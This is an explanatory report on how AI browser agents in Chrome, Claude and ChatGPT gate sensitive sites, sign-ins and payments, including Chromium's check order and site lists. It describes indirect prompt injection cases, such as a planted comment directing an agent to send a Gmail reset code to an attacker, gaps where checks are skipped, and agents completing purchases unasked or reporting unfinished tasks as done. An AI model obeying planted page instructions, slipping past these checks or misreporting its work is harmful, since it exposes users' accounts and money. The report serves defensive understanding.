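# Sensitive-site lists, password-manager sign-in checks and human handover in AI browser agents

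## What a browser agent can reach, and where the checks stand

A browser agent is an AI model that navigates, reads, clicks and types in a web browser to carry out a task the user describes in ordinary words. The model looks at a page and picks an action, the browser performs it, and the model looks at the result before picking the next one. As of December 2026, Google offers a browser agent inside Chrome called auto browse, Anthropic makes an extension called Claude in Chrome, and OpenAI has several agents under the ChatGPT name.

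Much of the usefulness and risk of these agents comes from their access to accounts the user is already signed in to. When a person logs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request. The site treats whoever sends that cookie as the account holder. This signed-in session can last for days or weeks after the login. An agent that runs in the user's own browser can use every such session, so agent makers have added checks that stop the agent or bring in the user at certain moments.

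### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a repeat prescription from an online pharmacy and pay for it. In Chrome, the agent's model, Gemini, first shows a plan and waits for the user to start the task. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini chooses which sites to use and may give them personal information, including information from connected services such as Google Workspace.

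Claude in Chrome works from screenshots of its tabs, so it can read the pharmacy's page as soon as the page is open. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in those tabs becomes part of the conversation. A pharmacy account page could show a name, a home address and a list of medicines, which the extension would capture before the agent clicked anything. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to process medical information, so under its guidance users should place the prescription order themselves.

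If the user is still logged in to a site from an earlier visit, the agent can use the account without a password prompt. The user may also be logged in to their email and bank in the same browser, although the task needs neither. For this reason, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts.

ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and keeps its own cookies. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that it does not use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins of the user's personal browser. The user has to log in to the pharmacy again there. That session persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so the separation protects only the accounts that the user has never opened in the cloud browser. Google's Gemini Spark, an agent that can use auto browse, may move from the local browser to a remote one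 if the user's computer shuts down mid-task, and this can change which accounts it can reach.

If the session has expired, the agent needs a login. Google Password Manager, which is built into Chrome, can supply one with the user's permission, and Google says it does not share the password with Gemini. Claude stops reading the page while 1Password, a separate password manager, fills in the login. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user types the login into a form whose contents the model cannot see. All three methods keep the agent from leaking the password or trying it on another site, but they don't limit what it can do in the pharmacy account afterwards, because it works inside the signed-in session.

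The last step is payment. If the pharmacy already has the user's card on file, one click on the order button spends money without the card number appearing on the screen. Otherwise, the card details must be entered in a form. Chrome's autofill has done this for years. In *The new era of browsing*, Google's launch post for auto browse, Tabriz presents the agent as an advance on autofill, but she does not say whether it can use the stored cards.

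### Hidden instructions and plain mistakes

One risk along this path is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in web content to make the agent act against its user's wishes. The attack is possible because the model takes in the user's request and the page's text together and cannot reliably tell which of them carries authority.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product it has since withdrawn, gives an example of an attack on a browser agent. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check the calendar and recent emails. The agent visits a page where somebody has planted a comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious website. The attacker doesn't need the user's computer or password. The attack works if the agent reads the comment, obeys it and can access the mailbox.

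Keeping to reputable sites does not fully protect an agent from indirect prompt injection. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it the primary new threat to agentic browsers and points out that it can arrive in user reviews or embedded third-party content, both of which an honest pharmacy's site may carry. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* mentions research, under the name BioShocking, in which malicious web content tricked browsing agents with access to logged-in accounts into exposing credentials.

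OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* states that instructions from a website cannot authorize ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists completing instructions from emails or web content among the things Claude may not do. These rules are hard to follow because the model must first recognise that a piece of text is an instruction from someone other than the user.

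The agent can also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Google warns that Gemini may click the wrong button, add the wrong quantity to a cart, complete a purchase without permission or report a task as done when it is not. On a pharmacy site, the agent might order last year's dose or send the parcel to an old address.

The user may be unable to tell a mistake from an attack by its result, since an unwanted order looks the same either way. Parker describes Chrome's confirmations as guardrails against "both model mistakes and adversarial input". But a check can work well against mistakes and badly against attacks. If it catches nine mistakes in ten, it prevents most of the harm from mistakes, but an attacker can search for the tenth case and use it repeatedly.

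### Where a check can sit, and what it can do

Parker's account of Chrome describes checks at three points: when the agent is about to open a site, sign in, or take an action with consequences. The same division fits the other products reasonably well. At each point the software can allow the step, block it, ask the user to confirm it before the agent continues, or hand over to the user. In a handover, the user performs the step personally, and the agent waits until the user gives the task back.

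Products differ in how they respond to each step. For the prescription order, the help pages of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and 1Password describe the following responses.

| Step | Chrome auto browse | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the pharmacy's site | Confirm, if Google lists the site as sensitive | Confirm in manual mode; in automatic mode, pause only when Claude's own screening calls for it | Confirm for every new website, by default |
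| Signing in | Confirm, then Google Password Manager fills in the login | Confirm, then 1Password fills in the login, if the user has connected it | Hand over: the user types the login into a secure form |
| Sending the prescription request | Confirm before submitting a form | Confirm before entering potentially sensitive information | Confirm, if the request counts as a consequential action |
| Paying | Hand over or confirm | Block | Confirm |

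The companies differ most in the last row. Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases whatever permissions the user has given, OpenAI lets ChatGPT pay once the user has agreed in the chat, and Google may ask the user to take over and finish the transaction. The action is the same in each case, so the differences reflect choices about how far to trust the agent and how often to interrupt the user.

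This table doesn't show how reliable each response is, which depends on what triggers it. A deterministic check is a fixed rule or list lookup that gives the same answer for the same input, whatever the page says. Chrome's confirmation for sensitive sites is deterministic because the browser compares the address with a list. A model-based check relies on an AI model's judgement, which can vary and can be wrong. Parker's wording reflects the difference. The agent "will require" a confirmation before it opens a listed site, but it "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message.

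Text on a web page cannot change a list of blocked sites. But the list covers only the sites on it, and Anthropic concedes that it has probably not captured every site in the categories it blocks. A model can assess an unlisted site, such as a pharmacy, but if it reads the page to do so, it is exposed to the same planted text as the agent it is supposed to supervise.

Google and Anthropic have handled this trade-off differently. Chrome has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page content, so that a web page cannot poison it directly. Parker accepts that this gives it less context. Claude's automatic screening can use the latest screenshot, which gives it more context but presumably also exposes it more to whatever the page displays.

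Any check tied to an address also needs a rule for which addresses count as the same place. Browsers separate data by origin, which is the combination of scheme (such as https), host and port. A site, as browser engineers use the term, is broader and includes all the subdomains under one registered domain. A pharmacy with its shop on one subdomain and its checkout on another is therefore one site with two origins. If a payment company supplies the card form in an embedded frame, that frame has a third origin and belongs to a different site.

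Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin generally cannot read data from another. An agent has to work across origins to be useful, for instance when it collects ingredients on one site and fills a cart on another. Parker warns that a compromised agent with no restrictions would in effect bypass Chrome's isolation between sites. Google addresses this by limiting the agent to origins relevant to the task.

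The distinction affects lists too. When OpenAI still offered ChatGPT agent, a workspace could block either an exact domain or a domain and all its subdomains. Blocking only the exact domain of the pharmacy's shop would have left its checkout open to the agent.

### From Operator to the products of late 2026

The products' names and their owners' plans have changed so often that older descriptions of their safeguards can mislead. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States, and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser. Operator included human handover from the start, and Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) reported a "takeover mode" for entering login credentials and payment details. On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI's *Introducing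 ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes. OpenAI has since withdrawn that product too, and directs users to ChatGPT Work and its cloud browser.

Anthropic's extension began as a pilot called Claude for Chrome in August 2025, according to AI Toolbox's *Claude for Chrome*, a third-party guide. The pilot's experimental autonomous mode was opt-in. The extension is now called Claude in Chrome and is available on all paid plans. Its newer side panel approves actions automatically by default unless the screening flags them.

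On 8 October 2025, 1Password announced Secure Agentic Autofill, which fills in a login for an agent after a person approves the request. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes an early-access release for customers of Browserbase, a platform for running browser agents. 1Password for Claude came later and requires a Mac.

OpenAI's full browser, ChatGPT Atlas, followed on 21 October 2025. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) said that the agent would pause on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. Atlas was only released for macOS. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports OpenAI's James Sun's explanation that getting people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the one they already used. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working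 on 9 August 2026, and its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser is no longer available.

Google published Parker's security design on 8 December 2025. It launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, in preview for subscribers to its two more expensive AI plans (SiliconANGLE, *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini*, 2026). Accounts of the Android release differ. *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) puts it in May, while *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reported on 18 August that it was rolling out across the United States. In early December 2026, Google extended auto browse to the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India.

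Some of OpenAI's current browser tools use a separate session, and others share the user's. The cloud browser has its own session, as does the desktop app's browser, described in OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. An extension lets ChatGPT work in the user's own Chrome, and OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists filling out a form on a site where the user is already signed in among the things ChatGPT can do. The cloud browser can also do more than it could at its release in summer 2026. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page told users to keep to public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. The current version covers sign-in and payment, so the cloud browser may now attempt the prescription order that was once outside its limits.

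## How Chrome checks a site before the agent opens it

Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source browser project, so anyone can read most of the code that decides whether auto browse may open a site. Parker's security post describes this decision as a check against a list of sensitive sites. The central file, `execution_engine.cc` (Chromium, 2025), combines that check with several others, and their order determines when the user sees a prompt. The file's copyright line is dated 2025, but the June 2026 version differs considerably from the early code.

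Chrome's public code doesn't include Gemini, which runs on Google's servers, or the lists of sites, which reach the browser as data. Google can also use settings to switch features on or off for some or all users without changing the code. The code therefore shows what Chrome can do, but a user's own copy may behave differently.

### When the check runs

When the agent tries to move a tab to a new address, Chromium uses a throttle, a piece of code that can hold back the page load until the address has been checked. The throttle runs when the request starts and again when a website redirects it. If a link opens a harmless address that redirects to a bank, Chrome therefore checks the bank's address too.

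The check also covers navigations that the agent did not request. In 2025, Chromium applied its set of allowed origins to every navigation, including those started by a page's content. Otherwise, once the agent opened a malicious page, a script on that page could send the tab somewhere else.

Chrome runs this check only on the address of the main page. If a shop embeds a card form from a payment company, Chrome does not check the payment company's address when it loads the form.

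Chrome immediately allows each navigation, cancels it and leaves the tab on its current page, or defers it while slower checks run.

### The order of the checks

The table gives the order in the June 2026 version. Chrome works down the rows until one of them settles the matter.

| Check | Result if it applies |
|---|---|
| Has an administrator set a rule for the destination? | Proceed or cancel, according to the rule |
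| Does a downloaded list allow or block this pair of source and destination? | Proceed or cancel, according to the list |
| Does the destination have the same origin as the current page? | Proceed |
| Has the user already confirmed this origin during the task? | Proceed without the sensitive-site lookup |
| Does the sensitive-site lookup find the destination? | Show a dialog, or cancel if prompts are off |
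| Has Chrome already allowed this origin for the task? | Proceed |
| None of the above: the origin is new but not sensitive | Proceed by default; with other settings, ask Google's server or the user |

Chrome can answer the first three questions at once, from data it already holds. The tab has to wait for the rest.

If an administrator has set a rule for a site, Chrome applies it and ends the check. If the organisation has allowed the site for the agent, Chrome opens it without consulting Google's pair list or the sensitive-site lookup. If the organisation has blocked it, Chrome silently cancels the navigation. According to a comment in Chromium's code, the user will not get a prompt, so an employee cannot override the block from the agent's panel.

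Chrome's response to a sensitive site depends on a setting called `prompt_user_for_sensitive_navigations`. According to Chromium, Chrome prompts the user if the setting is true and "just fail[s] the navigation" if it is false. The setting is true by default in Chromium's June 2026 settings, which matches Parker's description of a required confirmation. Google can therefore switch between prompting the user and blocking the site without editing the list.

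If the user agrees in the dialog, Chrome loads the page and remembers the origin. Chrome cancels the navigation if the user refuses or if an error occurs, for instance when the part of Chrome that should show the dialog is missing.

The user's confirmation lasts for one task. Chromium's diagram of the agent's code shows a separate execution engine for each task, and that engine holds the record of confirmed origins. A new task starts with an empty record, so the user will see the bank prompt again.

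Chromium makes an exception for prerendering, in which the browser loads a page in the background before anyone has opened it. If the page is sensitive or its origin is new, Chrome drops the background load without showing a prompt, because a dialog about a page the agent may never visit would be confusing. An ordinary navigation to the same page later would presumably go through the full check.

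### The list of source and destination pairs

The second row of the table refers to a list separate from the sensitive-site list. Chrome receives it through its component updater, which delivers data to the browser between releases. Chromium's code reads two groups of entries from the list, named "navigation_allowed" and "navigation_blocked" (Chromium, 2025).

Each entry has a "from" pattern and a "to" pattern, and Chromium (2025) matches an entry only if both fit. This allows narrower rules than a plain list of sites. For example, Google could block the agent from going directly from a webmail site to a file-sharing site, but still let it open each of them from elsewhere. To block a site from every starting point, Google could use a wildcard as the "from" pattern.

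The source is the page that the tab last finished loading. If a link on a shop's site redirects through an advertising tracker to a bank, the tracker's page never finishes loading, so Chrome still checks the shop and the bank as a pair. An attacker therefore cannot avoid a rule about two sites by putting a redirect between them.

If one entry in the list lacks a "from" or "to" field, or contains an invalid pattern, the 2025 code discards the whole group that contains it. A single typing error among the blocked pairs would therefore leave Chrome with no blocked pairs. The sensitive-site lookup would still work because it uses different data. In a newer parser for the browser's developer tools, DevTools, Chromium (2026) uses a safer method, which logs an error for an invalid entry, skips it and keeps the others.

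### What happens at a new site

Most websites are on neither list. The first time the agent reaches one of these sites in a task, Chrome checks whether the site is related to the user's request.

Parker's post describes a relevance check in which a variant of the User Alignment Critic, the model that reviews the agent's actions, looks at each new origin before Chrome adds it to the task. In the June 2026 code, the corresponding check depends on the setting `confirm_navigation_to_new_origins`, which is false by default. With that default, Chrome opens any new site that is not sensitive without asking the user or the server.

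The open-source code does not enforce the relevance check by default, but this does not prove that Chrome's users go without it. Google can turn the setting on remotely, and its servers may also vet a destination before they send the agent's instruction to the browser.

If Google turns the setting on, Chrome passes the new origin to the Gemini panel, which asks Google's server for approval. If the server refuses, Chrome cancels the navigation. Another setting has the user approve or reject each new site in a dialog instead. That would give the user more control but could produce a prompt every few seconds in a task such as comparing prices.

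The check also has a trial mode, which the developers call a "dark launch". In this mode, Chrome queries the server and records the response, but opens the site even if the response is to block it. This would let Google measure how often the check would interrupt real tasks before enforcing it.

Even with the setting on, the relevance check would probably not cover every new site. By default, Chrome automatically adds an origin to the task's allowed set when an instruction from the server names it, so the check would apply mostly to sites the tab reaches through a link, script or redirect. An automatic grant does not count as the user's confirmation, so Chrome still runs the sensitive-site lookup when the agent itself names a bank's site.

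### Paths that skip the sensitive-site lookup

A site can be on the sensitive list and still open without a prompt. This happens in the following cases:

- An administrator has allowed the site.
- The pair list allows the move from the current page.
- The agent is already on the same origin.
- The user has confirmed the origin earlier in the task.
- Somebody has switched the navigation check off. Chromium skips it if the feature is disabled or if the browser was started with an option that turns off the agent's safety checks.

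If Chrome checked only navigations, the same-origin rule would leave a gap. A user could start a task in a tab where their bank account is already open, and the agent could then move between pages on the bank's site without triggering the lookup.

Chrome closes most of this gap with a second check, which examines the address already open in a tab before the agent acts on the page. According to a comment in Chromium (2025), this check is needed because a task can start on a page that the agent never navigated to. If the page is sensitive, the June 2026 version shows the same kind of dialog as for a navigation. Chrome skips this check for origins it has already approved, so the user does not have to answer twice.

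The second check also consults the pair list, with the open page as both source and destination. If it finds a block, the action fails. This can happen even on a site that an administrator has allowed, because the administrator's permission lets the agent open the page, but Chrome can still find a block for it in the pair list.

The tab may change while the user reads the dialog, so Chrome compares the origin again before it carries out the action. If the origin has changed, the action fails, even if the user approved it. Otherwise, a page could redirect the tab and have the agent click on a site the user hadn't approved.

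Several other problems can stop the agent on a page. In January 2026, the problems Chromium distinguished included a numeric IP address instead of a domain name, an unsuitable URL scheme, a lookalike domain and a warning from Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites. By June, only a match on the sensitive-site list could lead to a dialog at this point. Any of the other problems made the action fail, and the user could not approve an exception.

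Some of these rules are stricter for the agent than for a person. Chromium's *site_policy_browsertest.cc* (2025), an automated test of the agent's site rules, checks that Chrome blocks the agent from accounts-google.com, which resembles a Google sign-in address. A person visiting that address would get only a mild safety tip. The test also checks that Chrome blocks the agent from every site if the user has turned Safe Browsing off, since Chrome then can't tell whether a site is dangerous.

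### When the lookup is unavailable

Chrome checks whether a site is sensitive through its Optimization Guide, a browser service that stores information from Google about particular sites. If this service is missing, for example because a setting has turned it off, Chrome must either stop the agent (failing closed) or let it continue (failing open).

In an early version of the site rules, Chromium (2025) blocked the agent if the service was unavailable. The code for this is at the end of the function, with the comment "Fail closed". The function let the agent act only if the service reported that the site was acceptable, so an answer of "unknown" also blocked the agent.

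If Chrome cannot start the lookup, the June 2026 navigation check instead treats the destination as not sensitive and continues to the next check. With the default settings for new sites, the agent would then open a bank's website without a prompt.

The 2025 function decided whether the agent could act on a page, and the June 2026 function decides whether a page may load, so comparing them does not show that Google reversed one rule. Chrome still runs the page check before the agent's first click, which could stop the agent then. But if the user is signed in to the bank, loading the page may display the account overview, and Gemini could read the balance without clicking anything.

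Failing closed means that a fault in the service makes the agent useless on every site, including those nobody considers sensitive. Failing open keeps the agent working, but the user loses the protection without noticing. Chromium fails closed elsewhere in the same process, stopping the navigation if the dialog or the server's response fails.

### The Bloom filter behind the list

A list of sensitive sites could be long, and Chrome has to search it without slowing the agent down. The 2025 browser test stores its list as a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether a name is in a set without storing the names.

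The filter starts as a row of *m* bits, all set to 0. To add a host such as bar.com, the browser runs the name through *k* hash functions. Each function turns the name into a position in the row, and the browser sets the bit at that position to 1. To look up a host, the browser calculates its *k* positions in the same way. If any bit at those positions is 0, the host is certainly not in the filter. If all are 1, the lookup returns a match.

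The match can be false because other hosts may have set the same bits, but a host that Google has added always matches as long as the browser has the current filter. This suits a safety list, where missing a bank would be worse than asking unnecessarily.

The probability of a false match follows from how full the row is. Adding one host sets up to *k* bits, so adding *n* hosts means setting a bit *kn* times. Each time, a particular bit has a chance of 1 − 1/*m* of being left alone. It therefore stays at 0 with a probability of about e^(−kn/m). An unlisted host produces a false match if all its *k* bits are 1, which has a probability of about

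(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Chromium's test uses a filter with 511 bits and 7 hash functions, and adds only one host to it. The formula gives the following results for a filter of that size.

| Hosts in the filter | Share of bits set to 1 | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1% | less than 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50 | about 50% | about 0.7% |
| 100 | about 75% | about 13% |

Doubling the number of hosts in the filter from 50 to 100 makes false matches about 17 times as common, so a filter that works well can quickly become inaccurate if its owner keeps adding sites without enlarging it.

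These numbers are test values and do not show how often Chrome makes this mistake for real users. Google could keep the error rate low with a small filter. With the same 7 hash functions, a filter of 150,000 bits (about 19 kilobytes) could hold 10,000 hosts with a false-match rate of about 0.1%.

The test requires Chrome to block sub.bar.com when only bar.com is in the filter, so the browser has to look up the parent domain as well as the full name. The extra lookup slightly raises the chance of a false match for an unlisted site.

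A false match causes a needless prompt, or a needless block if prompts are off. Because the check is deterministic, the error recurs on every visit. A wrongly matched gardening shop would trigger the same warning as a bank for every user with that version of the filter, until Google changed it.

### Agent Origin Sets

The sensitive-site list deals with the danger of particular sites. Google's plan for limiting the agent on all other sites is a design called Agent Origin Sets. Parker describes two sets of origins, which Chrome tracks for each session:

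- **Read-only origins** are those whose content Gemini may take in.
- **Read-writable origins** are those where the agent may also act, for instance by clicking or typing.

A gating function decides which origins belong to the task. It does not receive untrusted web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions to approve that page's origin. The planning model can propose an origin but cannot add it without the function's approval.

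Suppose a user wants to buy a kettle and asks the agent to read some reviews first. The shop would be read-writable, and the review site would be read-only. If somebody had planted an instruction in a review to post the user's address in the comments, the agent could not type the address there, even if the model followed the instruction. The user's mailbox would be in neither set, so Gemini could not read it.

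The division also applies within a page. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin outside the sets, Chrome does not pass the frame's content to the model. This keeps hidden instructions and unrelated data in the frame from reaching the model. Parker says that Google separates reading from writing in a similar way when the model uses tools other than web pages.

A web address can itself carry data, so blocking clicks and typing on a site can't prevent every leak to it. A compromised model could put the user's reset code in an attacker's address and open it, and the attacker would receive the code as soon as Chrome requested the page. Parker therefore adds a fixed check that restricts the addresses the model generates to known, public ones.

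In December 2025, Parker wrote that Google had "initially implemented a simpler version" that tracked only the read-writable set. He explained that it is hard to find the right balance without seeing how users' tasks interact with the limits. In the simpler version, the agent may both read and act on any site in the set. It could then also type on the review site in the example, so the planted instruction could work.

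The June 2026 code still resembles the simpler version. Its execution engine records which origins Chrome has allowed and which the user has confirmed, but it doesn't distinguish between reading and writing. Chromium's function for adding "writable" origins puts them in the same allowed set as the others. The settings also include a screenshot method that can hide embedded frames from other sites, which is off by default.

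An allowed set restricts the agent only if Chrome stops it from leaving the set. With the default setting for new sites, Chrome opens an unfamiliar origin even if it is outside the set. The strength of this protection therefore depends heavily on how Google has configured the browser and on what its servers are set not to request.

### A shop, a bank and a new site

Suppose a user has shop.example open and asks the agent to return a kettle, check whether an earlier refund has reached their account at bank.example, and find a nearby counter where they can drop off the parcel. The bank is on the sensitive-site list. No administrator's rule or listed pair applies, and Chrome is using its June 2026 default settings.

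On the shop's site, Chrome checks the page that is already open before the agent's first click and finds no problem. The agent then opens the order history, which has the same origin, so Chrome lets it proceed at once. The returns form is on a different origin, returns.shop.example, so Chrome holds the navigation while it checks whether the site is listed as sensitive. It finds no listing and opens the form without asking the user.

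The agent now requests bank.example. Chrome adds the origin to the allowed set because the agent's instruction names it, but the user has not confirmed it. The lookup finds the bank, and Chrome shows a dialog. If the user refuses, the tab stays on the shop's site and the agent has to continue without access to the bank's site. If the user agrees, Chrome opens the page and stores the confirmation.

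The bank then sends the tab to login.bank.example to sign in. This address also counts as listed under the subdomain rule in Chromium's test. The user's confirmation covers only the exact origin bank.example, so Chrome shows a second dialog for what most people would consider the same bank. A setting can make the check for new sites treat a whole site as one, but the check for sensitive sites is still based on origins, according to Chromium's comments.

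With the refund confirmed, the agent opens a new site, parcels.example, to find a counter. The site is not sensitive, so Chrome lets the agent through. A script on the page then moves the tab to offers.example, which nobody has mentioned. Chrome looks up that site too, finds nothing and allows it. The server could have refused at this point if Google had turned on the server's relevance check.

Now suppose offers.example contains a planted instruction telling the agent to return to the bank and transfer money. The user confirmed bank.example a few minutes ago, so Chrome opens it without a new dialog. The first dialog protected the user from an unexpected first visit, but not from a later visit for a different purpose. Chrome's other defences, such as the confirmation before a payment, would have to stop the transfer.

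### The code after June 2026

Chromium's developers reorganised this part of the browser over the summer. By August 2026, the files for the pair list, the record of allowed origins and the settings were no longer in the agent's main folder. DevTools was by then using a new shared component called `origin_gating`.

A browser feature gives the component a list of tests and specifies which events each test covers, such as a request to open a page. The component uses these tests to decide whether to allow an event. DevTools supplies a single test, based on lists of allowed and blocked addresses. If there is a list of allowed addresses, the test blocks any address that is on neither list.

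The new component also has places for an administrator's policy, a check on whether an origin needs the user's confirmation, and a default decision when no test gives an answer. DevTools uses none of these, but they closely match the agent's checks, so Google probably designed the component with the agent in mind. With this design, the order of the checks could become part of the agent's configuration, which would make it easier for Google to add or reorder checks.

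## Which sites are listed, and what the lists miss

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI describe their sensitive-site lists by category, with a few examples, but don't give the individual addresses. The table shows the categories they name and how their agents respond to each.

| Product | Categories the company names | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome auto browse | Banking transactions, personal medical information | Confirm before opening |
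| Claude in Chrome | Financial sites | Confirm before opening |
| Claude in Chrome | Adult content, known pirated content | Block |
| ChatGPT Atlas, until August 2026 | Financial institutions | Pause to make sure the user is watching |

Google's two examples come from Parker's security post. The Atlas entry comes from OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, which gives financial institutions as its only example of "specific sensitive sites". OpenAI's current cloud browser asks before every new website by default, so it doesn't need a category list to decide when to ask.

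Finance is the only category named in all three companies' lists, and only Google's list mentions medical sites. Anthropic's advice to users adds healthcare and government accounts, legal documents, and work accounts with sensitive company data. A user on a hospital's patient portal therefore has to remember that advice, unless Anthropic's list is broader than its examples.

Anthropic does not explain why it blocks adult and pirated content. Listing banks protects accounts an attacker might target. Blocking pirate sites may instead keep the agent away from pages more likely to carry malicious text, though Anthropic could also have legal or reputational reasons.

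### Anthropic's change on financial sites

Anthropic began with a stricter rule for banks. Its *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, dated 25 August 2025, announced a trial with 1,000 subscribers in which Claude could not use sites for financial services, adult content or pirated content. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reported the same three categories two days later.

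Anthropic's safety page now lists only adult and pirated sites as blocked, and says that Claude asks permission before opening a financial site. But Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists financial services, banking, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories that Claude blocks by default.

The troubleshooting page describes the newer side panel as already running on Pro plans, while the safety page describes that change as coming in the next few weeks, so at least part of the troubleshooting page is newer. Anthropic may have updated one paragraph of it and left an old list of categories further down. Neither page gives a date for the change from blocking to asking.

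The two rules differ mainly in what Claude can read. Suppose a user wants to know whether a refund has arrived. If Claude blocks the bank's site, the user has to check for themselves. If Claude asks and the user agrees, it can open the account page and check for the refund, but it also captures the balance and recent payments. Claude isn't allowed to transfer money under either rule.

A permission can also last much longer than the task. According to Anthropic, Claude needs approval for every action on certain websites, which probably include financial ones. The prompt there lets the user allow one action, decline, or always allow actions on the site. If the user chooses "always allow" for a bank, Claude can return to the site in later tasks without asking, until the user revokes the permission in the extension's settings. It still has to ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially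 sensitive information or grants an authorisation. In Chrome, by comparison, the user's confirmation of a bank's site expires when the task ends.

In "Skip all approvals" mode, Claude may open a financial site without asking, because it doesn't pause for approval and nothing checks its actions automatically. Anthropic gives a short list of actions that need explicit permission in every mode, but opening a financial site is not on it.

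### Lists that administrators write

A company that deploys a browser agent can add its own rules, using a blocklist of sites the agent may not use or an allowlist of the only sites it may use. If the administrator forgets to list a bank, an agent with only a blocklist can open the bank's site. An allowlist prevents this, but it also blocks any harmless site the administrator forgets, such as a supplier's, which stops useful work there until somebody adds the site.

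For Chrome, Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, names three policies:

- `GeminiActOnWebSettings`, which controls whether people can use auto browse at all
- `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs`, which holds the allowed addresses
- `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs`, which holds the blocked ones

Adding a site to the allowed list also removes Google's confirmation prompt there, so a finance department that added its bank's site to save staff some clicks would lose the prompt on that site. Google warns that Admin console changes can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, so an administrator who blocks a site during an incident can't assume the block takes effect immediately.

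Google's pages conflict on whether organisations can use auto browse yet. According to a note on the help page, it is not available to managed users, meaning people whose browser or account an organisation controls. But Google Cloud has announced that administrators can now turn it on by policy for eligible users of Workspace, Google's office suite. Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* describe an earlier stage, in which Chrome 144 brought the feature to some users outside organisations. The help page's note is therefore probably out of date.

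Anthropic added site lists that administrators control in December 2025, when it opened the extension to all its paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* recommends that organisations start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it over time. The same lists apply to the Chrome extension and to the browser built into Claude's desktop app. They restrict only Claude, so if an employee types a blocked address into the built-in browser, the page still loads, with a banner about the organisation's policy, but Claude's tools stay off there.

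The default is stricter for organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Their extension is off until an account owner enables it. Even then, Claude cannot open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

OpenAI's rules are more detailed. An administrator can set access, uploads, downloads and a debugging connection separately for each site, according to its *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. An agent could then be allowed to read a supplier's catalogue but not to upload files there. The administrator identifies each site by an origin, such as https://example.com, or uses a pattern that covers several hosts.

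If a site matches several of OpenAI's rules, a rule that blocks it overrides any that allow it. An administrator can therefore allow all of a supplier's subdomains and block the one with payment settings. But a rule that allows one subdomain has no effect if another rule blocks them all. To allow only one subdomain, the administrator has to block all sites by default and add a rule that allows that subdomain.

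An allowlist doesn't keep out planted instructions, because outsiders can send messages and share files through the email and document storage services that most companies would allow. People who use an agent privately have no administrator, so they depend on the vendor's list and their own decisions at each prompt.

### Small and new sites

Security companies have categorized websites for decades so that schools and employers can block some of them, and how well they have done it gives an idea of how hard it is to build a complete list. In *Mis-shapes, Mistakes, Misfits*, Vallina, Le Pochat and colleagues (2020) studied 13 of these services, collecting labels for 4.4 million domains and counting how many had any meaningful label. The table shows five services that differ widely.

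| Service | 1,000 most popular domains | Domains ranked below 1 million | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | 100% | 94% | 94% |
| FortiGuard | 100% | 93% | 94% |
| Forcepoint | 98% | 48% | 53% |
| Bitdefender | 93% | 27% | 32% |
| OpenDNS | 78% | 16% | 15% |

Some services label almost every popular domain but only a minority of obscure ones. Large banks have popular domains, but a village savings bank or a single doctor's practice is likely to have an obscure one. Even McAfee, which labels 94% of the domains in the sample, leaves about 260,000 unlabelled.

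The drop for Forcepoint and Bitdefender may have been smaller than it looks. Vallina and colleagues retrieved both services' labels through VirusTotal, a site that combines results from several security companies, and found that it could represent a service inaccurately. Trend Micro labelled 98% of the 1,000 most popular domains when they queried it directly, but only 55% through VirusTotal.

The study also didn't test the lists in Chrome or Claude. A browser company only has to find the banks and other sites it cares about, not label the whole web. For banks, it could start from regulators' registers of licensed institutions. Google also knows of far more websites than a small security company does. The study therefore shows where gaps are likely, but not how large they are in an agent's list.

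Most visits are to popular sites, so omitting small sites from a list affects few visits overall, but it affects the same people each time. If Google's list lacks a particular credit union, that credit union's members never see the prompt for their main bank account, and they may not know that customers of larger banks do.

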